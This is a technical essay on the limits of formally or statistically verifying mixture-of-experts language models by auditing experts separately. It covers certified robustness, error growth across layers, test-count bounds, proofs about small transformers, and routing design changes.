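1. Run the model on hundreds of copies of the text with random words masked. In each layer, put the experts that are most consistently among the most used into a pool, and calculate how many word changes the pool can withstand.
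2. Restrict the model to these pools and certify its answer, whichever experts it selects from them.
3. Add up the permitted probabilities of error, which were 5% for all the layers together and 5% for the answer.

For Qwen1.5-MoE, the method certified none of the 100 film reviews tested when it required exactly the same experts. With a pool of 12 of the 60 experts in each layer, it certified 64, and attacks broke four of those certificates. With a pool of 24, it certified 69, but attacks broke 31.

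If each certificate is wrong with a probability of at most 10%, attacks should not break 45% of them, so something in the argument must be failing. One weakness is that the pool is based on the experts used most across the whole text, so a single token can still select an expert outside it. The restricted model then differs from the original. Another weakness is that the researchers masked only a fifth of the words, so a changed word remains visible in 80% of the copies, and the other 20% can't decide a majority vote. The certificates therefore depend on an estimate of how much the copies with the visible word can change, and that estimate may be wrong.

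In tests on film reviews, attacks broke more than 30% of earlier certificates, a failure Wang and colleagues blame on changing routes. They found that changing words altered the selected experts for over half of tokens. But the basic proof for random masking applies to any fixed function from text to labels, whatever happens inside it, so changing routes can't be the whole explanation. An auditor could still prove that the selected experts stay within a pool and then cover every route inside it, as long as the proof applies to each token in each layer.

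### How errors grow over 48 layers

Small differences between states can compound from layer to layer, whether they come from a change to the prompt or from replacing an expert with a simplified description that is slightly wrong. If every layer can amplify a difference by 10%, 48 layers can amplify it about 97-fold. At 1% per layer, they can amplify it only about 1.6-fold.

| Most that each layer can amplify a difference | A difference of 1 at the start can become | A new difference of 1 from every layer can add up to |
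|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 48 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 61 |
| 5% | 10.4 | 188 |
| 10% | 97 | 960 |
| 100% | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The last column matters for mixtures of experts because a change of route can make a layer's output jump, however small the original difference was. Each jump counts as a new difference that later layers can amplify.

Keeping the amplification close to zero is difficult because each layer adds its output to the state. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) notes that, with this addition, even a component that returns its input unchanged doubles any difference between two inputs.

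Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with constrained weights and calculated an upper limit on how much each model could amplify a difference between inputs. A model with 145 million parameters predicted about 39% of tokens correctly, matching an ordinary model, but its calculated limit was 10²⁶⁴. Its largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. Activation size doesn't directly measure amplification, but they take this as a sign that the model operates far from its worst case. Another model, with a limit of 10, predicted only 21% of tokens correctly.

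Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran into the same problem with a one-layer transformer that picks the largest of four numbers. Checking all 16.8 million inputs proved an average accuracy of 99.92%. A second proof, which used some knowledge of how the model works, took about four million times less computation and guaranteed at least 95.3%. A third, 16 times shorter than the second, guaranteed only about 70%. Gross and colleagues explain that some parts of the model look like noise, and a proof must allow for the worst way these parts could combine. The resulting error can grow quickly from component to component even when the actual noise is small.

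An auditor who replaces experts with short descriptions would have to deal with such errors in all 48 layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) suggests a way to measure part of them. It covers proofs that describe a model in terms of features, each standing for a concept, and gives a formula for the error that arises when several features affect the same neuron. An auditor could use a similar formula to find the experts whose short descriptions leave out the most.

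### If the audits are only statistical

Most audits test samples of a model's behavior rather than prove limits on it, so an auditor might settle for a statistical guarantee. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of a guarantee that a model will respond safely to a random prompt from a stated distribution with probability at least 0.99. Could audits of single experts establish such a guarantee?

Let pᵢ be the probability that expert i fails its audit's standard at least once while the model answers a random prompt. The probability that any expert fails is at most the sum of all the pᵢ, even if their failures are related. To keep that sum within 1% using the same limit for all 6,144 experts, each pᵢ can be at most about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Showing this for one expert at 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million prompts without a failure. But if the auditor makes 6,144 separate claims at 95% confidence, several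 hundred of them could be wrong. For 95% confidence that all the claims are true, each expert needs about 7.2 million prompts without a failure.

An auditor who needs to bound only the total of the experts' failure probabilities needs far fewer tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 2020 result that bounds a whole system's failure probability using failure-free tests of its components. If the system can fail only when some expert fails, 300 failure-free tests of each expert are enough. The probability that every expert passes n independent tests is at most e^(−n × Σpᵢ), where pᵢ is the failure probability of expert i. If the total, Σpᵢ, were 1% or more, every expert would pass all 300 of its tests less than 5% of the time. All the experts together would need 1.8 million tests, the same number that one expert needed before.

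The auditor could use even fewer prompts by monitoring all the experts on the same ones. If no expert fails on 299 random prompts, the probability that any expert fails on a new one is below 1%, at 95% confidence. But testing the model's answers directly takes no more prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the same figure of 299 for a harmful-output rate of 1%, and seven of the eight test suites it reviews are at least that large. The largest has 2,100 prompts, and a model with no failures on any of them would have an upper bound of 0.14% on its rate. For a purely statistical guarantee, auditing experts separately therefore takes more work than testing the whole model.

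It also supports a weaker conclusion. The full inequality is

P(model fails) ≤ Σ pᵢ + P(model fails although every expert passes)

and tests of single experts say nothing about the last term. Recall the two experts that supply a dangerous ingredient and the method for using it. Both always pass, so their failure probabilities are zero, but their equal mixture breaks the rule. If 2% of prompts run these experts together with equal weights, the layer breaks the rule on 2% of prompts while the sum of the pᵢ is zero. More samples of each expert would not reveal this.

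The layer-by-layer proof can make the last term zero. Suppose the auditor has proved that the output has property Q whenever every expert stays within its limit. The model can then fail only if some expert exceeds its limit, so the sum is an upper bound on the model's failure rate. The auditor can audit the experts by sampling, but still needs proofs about how the model combines them.

Recording only a pass or a fail also discards information that could describe how errors combine. Blech (2012), in *On Compositional Reasoning for Guaranteeing Probabilistic Properties*, tracks full error distributions through a system. In one example, three sensors measure the same quantity with independent errors, and the system averages their readings. The average is usually more accurate than a single sensor, but it would be no better if all three made the same error. To apply this approach to experts,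 an auditor would have to measure how their outputs vary together.

The auditor must also state what counts as one test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers count tests in incompatible ways when they report zero or near-zero results. One counted repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks with 30 attempts each. In an audit of an expert, a test could be one prompt or one run of the expert. A 1,000-token prompt in Qwen3-30B-A3B takes 384,000 expert runs, so a budget of 1% per prompt allows an average failure rate of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ per run. An auditor who applied the limit of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to runs instead of prompts would allow 0.6 failures per prompt on average.

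Looking inside the model can still reduce the number of tests needed when a failure is rare and the auditor knows the steps that lead to it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes multilevel splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event as a product of larger probabilities. In the example of the poison and the dose, signals a and b each occur in one prompt in 10,000, and both occur together in one in 100 million. Random testing would need about 300 million clean prompts to show that the combination is that rare. An auditor who knew about both signals could first estimate how often a occurs, then collect prompts that contain a and estimate how often b occurs among them. Each step would take tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, provided the auditor could generate prompts containing a efficiently.

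## Where has a whole model been verified, and which designs would help?

A mixture of experts is easiest to verify when it has one layer and runs one expert at a time. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) built and verified mixtures of this kind in *MoËT*. Their experts are decision trees, which select an action through yes-or-no tests on the input. A gate acts as the router by scoring the experts, and the verified version runs only the highest-scoring one.

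### One layer, one expert at a time

The verified mixtures play CartPole, a game in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The best ones had two experts, and neither tree asked any questions. One expert always pushes left and the other always pushes right. In one mixture, the right-pushing expert acts whenever

2.18p + 7.22v + 20.64θ + 25.33ω > −1

Here p and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. Either expert alone would soon let the pole fall, so keeping it balanced depends entirely on the gate. An auditor could therefore describe both experts perfectly in a few words and still know almost nothing about the controller.

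Vasic and colleagues verified the gate and the experts together, in three steps:

1. They wrote the gate, the trees and the cart's physics as one logical formula. The gate uses a softmax, whose exponentials are hard for automatic solvers. But the expert with the highest score also has the highest exponential, so the formula only has to compare scores.
2. They added the condition that the pole tilts too far at some step.
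3. They gave the formula to Z3, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. For every mixture they tested, Z3 proved that none exist.

The result covers ten steps of a game that can last 200, and it assumes a linear approximation of the physics. Verification took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds with two experts, but up to 336 seconds with eight. Over ten steps, two experts can act in 1,024 different sequences and eight can act in about a billion, although a solver can rule out many sequences at once.

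For a rule about a single step, an auditor could check these experts separately. One expert produces the whole output, without averaging, so the controller obeys the rule if each expert obeys it on every input for which the gate selects that expert. Suppose the cart is at rest in the centre, and the rule forbids pushing left while the pole is leaning and falling to the right. The left-pushing expert breaks this rule if the auditor tests it on all inputs. But in these states p and v are zero while θ and ω are positive, so the sum is above −1 and the gate selects the other expert. The left-pushing expert therefore obeys the rule on every input the gate sends it, and the auditor can work out which inputs those are from the gate alone.

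### Mixtures that people can read

Later interpretable mixtures let people follow how a model reaches a prediction, but they weren't designed to prove that it never behaves in a certain way. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) describes mixtures for tables and time series in which a simple expert, such as a linear regression, handles each case. If the gate is also simple, the whole model can be written as an exact formula. On 15 datasets, these mixtures were about as accurate as leading neural networks.

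An exact formula makes verification easier, but someone still has to choose a property and prove it. Some of the designs also leave much of the model opaque. In one version, a gate sends difficult cases to an ordinary neural network. On a retail task, simple experts could handle about 40% of cases without loss of accuracy, leaving about 60% for the neural network. For time series, the gate's inputs also include the recent errors of all the experts, so a proof about which expert runs would have to account for those errors.

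*A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) combines decision trees with two other kinds of simple classifier. The model averages the probabilities from all the experts, so it can choose a class that no expert ranks first, just as a mixture can choose a forbidden word that none of its experts would. The paper proves that, with a suitable learning rate, an update to the gate during training never lowers the quantity it is meant to raise, but this doesn't limit what the finished model predicts.

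### What changes when the layers are stacked

Little of what made the cart controller easy to verify remains true of a large language model.

| Cart controller | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|
| One expert produces the whole output | Eight experts per layer add to a state that attention and earlier layers also change |
| The gate reads four physical measurements | Each router reads a state that earlier experts have changed |
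| Only the highest score matters | The weights of all eight selected experts matter |
| An auditor can work out each expert's inputs from the gate | An expert's reachable inputs depend on every earlier layer |
| An output is a push to the left or right | An output is a vector of 2,048 numbers |

Limits that survive averaging can deal with the weights, but the changing state is a bigger problem. In the cart controller, a single linear inequality separates the inputs of the two experts. Each router in a language model also compares linear scores, but it computes them from a state that earlier layers have produced nonlinearly. If an auditor traced the boundary between two experts in layer 20 back to the embedding table, that boundary would be curved and probably broken into many pieces. Attention also makes the boundary for one token depend on the tokens before it.

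### Proofs about small transformers

Researchers have proved useful guarantees about complete transformers, but only for very small models. Gross and colleagues studied a transformer that picks the largest of four numbers. It has one attention head and no feed-forward network or normalisation. Its dimensions imply about 8,300 parameters, while a single expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has more than 500 times as many.

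The model solves its task with an attention head that gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used the model's structure to prove that if it correctly answers certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also answer the remaining sequences correctly. This let them guarantee 95.3% accuracy without testing all 16.8 million inputs.

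Their attempts at shorter proofs show how small errors add up. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The product's strongest component is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the product with that component causes little error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst way the errors could combine, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

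The method used to bound the leftover errors also mattered. For one simplified component, a standard method guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%, while a method designed for comparing the scores of different answers guaranteed 63%.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer. Each network receives two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and must compute the result of combining them. The researchers used their explanation of the network to build an idealised copy, then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. If the copy's lead for the right answer is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right. The method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and it ran three times faster than testing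 every input. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either of two earlier explanations of the same kind of network, although other researchers had found both convincing.

In these cases, people had to work out how a network functioned and write a proof to match. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes a more automatic method and tries it on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a tool that describes the states at many layers with a single list of features. The proof then tracks how far the description can be from the real state:

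error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer

K is the most the layer can amplify a difference. The researchers obtained useful limits within single feed-forward layers, but none for the whole model. Even without worst-case assumptions, the description got worse with depth. Replacing a feed-forward layer's real activity with the crosscoder's version preserved more than 90% of that layer's benefit to the model in the first layer, but only 13% in the last.

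Some of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature supplied 30% of a neuron's total input from features. The researchers retrained the crosscoder with a penalty on such overlaps and raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. They also report initial evidence that these interactions could help detect models with hidden backdoors. An auditor could therefore use the measure to look for problems, though it can't yet support a proof that there are none.

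Two other approaches from 2026 prove narrower statements. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tests whether properties of attention, such as which tokens receive the most of it, stay the same under all small changes to one input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* looks for circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. For several vision models, it proves that a circuit agrees with the full network across a continuous range of inputs, or while the activity of the other components varies within set limits. A similar result for a mixture of experts could show that a few experts determine the answer to a group of similar inputs. An auditor could then concentrate on those experts, but only for inputs in that group.

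### How large a network can verifiers handle?

How large a network can be verified depends on the property being checked. An auditor can calculate a crude bound on the length of an expert's output vector from its three matrices, even if the expert is enormous. But proving that a network always chooses the right answer can be difficult even when the network has only a few thousand parameters.

| Model | Size | Property | Result |
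|---|---|---|---|
| Cart controller, Vasic and colleagues | 2 to 8 decision trees | The pole stays up for ten steps | Proved for simplified physics |
| Networks that combine reorderings, Wu and colleagues | One hidden layer | Accuracy on all 14,400 inputs | At least 95% for 45% of the networks |
| Transformer that picks the largest number, Gross and colleagues | About 8,300 parameters | Accuracy on all 16.8 million inputs | At least 95.3%, when the true figure is 99.92% |
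| Story-writing model, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* | 33 million parameters | Performance on a dataset | No useful limit for the whole model |
| Transformer with constrained weights, Newhouse and colleagues | 145 million parameters | How much a difference between inputs can grow | A valid limit of 10²⁶⁴, too large to be useful |

According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), most specialised verifiers prove that a network's outputs stay within certain ranges, or satisfy linear constraints, whenever its inputs do, and some newer ones can also handle polynomial constraints. Networks that engineers use as controllers suit these tools well because they are light enough to run in real time and have a few well-defined inputs and outputs. Examples include controllers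 for cooling towers at the physics laboratory CERN and systems that advise pilots.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, write that verifying large language models and similar systems still faces severe problems with both scale and specification. Faster verifiers would help with scale but not with specification, because nobody has a formula for "helps someone make a nerve agent". Zheng and colleagues recommend building explicit interfaces around large models and concentrating formal proofs on the parts for which people can define correctness.

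### Dividing a system outside the network

Engineers have had more success dividing a system that contains a neural network than dividing the network itself. Daggitt and colleagues work on Vehicle, a language for stating requirements on neural networks. In their main example, a network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 units. The proof that the car stays on the road has two parts:

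1. A verifier proves a condition on the network. If the current position reading x and the previous reading y are both between −3.25 and 3.25, the steering command u must satisfy |u + 2x − y| < 1.25. The network therefore steers back towards the centre and against the car's recent drift.
2. A theorem prover shows that any controller that meets this condition keeps the car on the road forever.

If engineers retrain the network, they only have to repeat the first part. Daggitt and colleagues carried out the second part in four theorem provers and used the same approach to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely.

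They treat the network as a single component because they think it "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition". That may be too strong for a mixture of experts, since Herbst and colleagues could describe many experts fairly well. But a proof needs exact conditions, and a description like "responds to Iranian administrative geography" isn't exact enough. The inputs and outputs of the car's controller are two positions and a steering command, whose meanings the engineers fixed in advance, whereas those of an expert are 2,048 numbers whose meanings emerged during training and could change if someone retrained another part of the model.

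*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs with tests and assumptions. One of its examples is a car with automatic emergency braking, divided into a perception system, a control system and brakes. The perception system uses the median reading from three distance sensors: a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee the radar if the car in front is wide enough and the laser if there is no rain or snow, but not the camera. If the radar and the laser are both within 1 metre of the true distance, the median is too, however wrong the camera is. But a camera error of 300 metres could move an average of the three readings by about 100 metres. An expert layer averages its experts' outputs, so one expert that breaks its limit can affect the whole layer.

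Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated situations, so Vin and colleagues could devote all their testing to the other 65%. After eight hours, they could guarantee at least a 94.59% probability that the car kept its distance, compared with 91.55% when they tested the system as a whole. In a second example, a drone flying beside a wall, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%. The improvement comes from the sensor guarantees, which the researchers assumed, and not simply from dividing the system, and an auditor of experts has no manufacturer's guarantees to start from.

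Writing the proofs may not be the main obstacle. The researchers spent a long time writing the braking system's proofs by hand, but the AI system Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes, and a proof checker confirmed them. AI can also speed up proof-writing for language models, but that doesn't change whether an expert stays within its limit.

The braking system also contains a filter that overrides the ordinary throttle controller and brakes fully if the car in front seems too close. Vin and colleagues' proof that the filter works doesn't rely on any guarantee about the ordinary controller. A designer could try something similar in a mixture of experts by adding a step that caps each layer's reading at a fixed limit. That limit would hold without any audits of the experts. The effect on the model's performance is unknown.

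### Design changes and what they cost

The five other architectural changes below could make particular parts of a proof easier, but there is little evidence about their downsides. Only one, a persistent routing state, was designed specifically for auditing. Javat and Kazakov (2026) built and tested it in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*.

| Change | What it would make easier | Evidence |
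|---|---|---|
| Top-1 routing | Covering all routes and using rules that averaging breaks | Untested as an aid to verification |
| No shared expert | Limiting what a layer adds | Mixed results on performance |
| Separate parts of the state for reading and writing | Ruling out interactions between experts | Untested |
| Routing margins | Keeping routes stable under small changes | Untested |
| Persistent routing state | Tracing how earlier layers influenced a route | Less than 1% more computation, with little change in perplexity |

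**Top-1 routing** would make a language model more like the cart controller. If each layer ran one expert with a weight of 1, the routed output would be that expert's output. Each router in Qwen3-30B-A3B would have 128 possible choices instead of 1.43 trillion. But a swap between experts at the cutoff would replace the whole routed output instead of at most an eighth of it. A fixed weight of 1 would also make the router harder to train, because a small change in its scores would usually have no effect on the output. If the weight varied instead, the layer would shrink the expert's output, and rules that set a minimum could fail.

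**Removing the shared expert** would halve the limit on what a layer can add, if the routed weights sum to one. The benefit is modest, because an auditor could get the same reduction by halving the limit for each expert. It is unclear whether removal would make the model perform worse, because experiments by Tencent and the OLMoE team gave conflicting results. The model would probably also depend more on its routers, as Li and colleagues' comparison suggests.

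**Giving experts separate parts of the state** to read and write could prevent some interactions. If expert C can't read any of the entries that expert A can write to, A can't influence C directly. The same separation would have to apply to attention and to any experts between A and C, or one of these could copy A's signal into entries that C reads. Normalisation would also need changing, because it rescales each entry according to the size of all the others. A strict separation might also remove useful interactions. If the 128 experts in a layer divided the 2,048 entries equally, each could write to only 16.

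**Routing margins** would keep the lowest selected score well above the highest unselected one. Training could encourage this by penalising near-ties. If the margin were larger than any rounding error, different software would select the same experts. But no router can have a margin everywhere, because the straight line between two inputs with different routes contains at least one tie. Real prompts produce separate points, so training might keep them all away from ties, but a proof usually covers a continuous set of states. If that set contains a tie, the auditor still has to consider both routes.

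**A persistent routing state** gives the routers a separate record of 128 numbers that the experts can't read. Each layer adds something to the record, and later routers use it along with the ordinary state. The record's influence on a router can therefore be split exactly by layer. Suppose a router in layer 10 scores expert 3 above expert 7, and the record accounts for 0.6 of the gap. That 0.6 might consist of 0.5 from layer 2, 0.3 from layer 6 and −0.2 from layer 8.

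Javat and Kazakov tested this in two families of models with about 1.4 billion parameters, each with 16 routed experts per layer. Perplexity rose by 0.19% in one family and fell by 0.06% in the other. Average benchmark scores fell by 0.05 and 0.16 percentage points, but the second estimate is too uncertain to rule out a drop of more than a point. The routers relied heavily on the record. Removing its influence changed the router's choice of two experts in 87.6% of decisions in one family and 69.9% in the other.

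The breakdown explains only part of each choice, because routers still read the ordinary state. It also doesn't reliably identify the layer that matters most. When the researchers removed contributions one at a time and let the model recompute, the breakdown's ranking correlated with the actual effects at 0.37 in one family and 0.82 in the other. A method based on gradients reached 0.77 and 0.89. Other methods can trace similar influences in ordinary mixtures without a change to the architecture.

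The record's most useful feature for a guarantee may be that its numbers always stay between −5 and 5. For any two experts, an auditor can add up the absolute differences between their weights on the record and multiply the sum by 5. The record can't shift the gap between their scores by more than this on any prompt. The ordinary state can still shift the gap, so this limit alone can't rule out any route. Each layer calculates its addition to the record from the shared expert's activity, so a designer who removed the shared expert would need another source for those additions.
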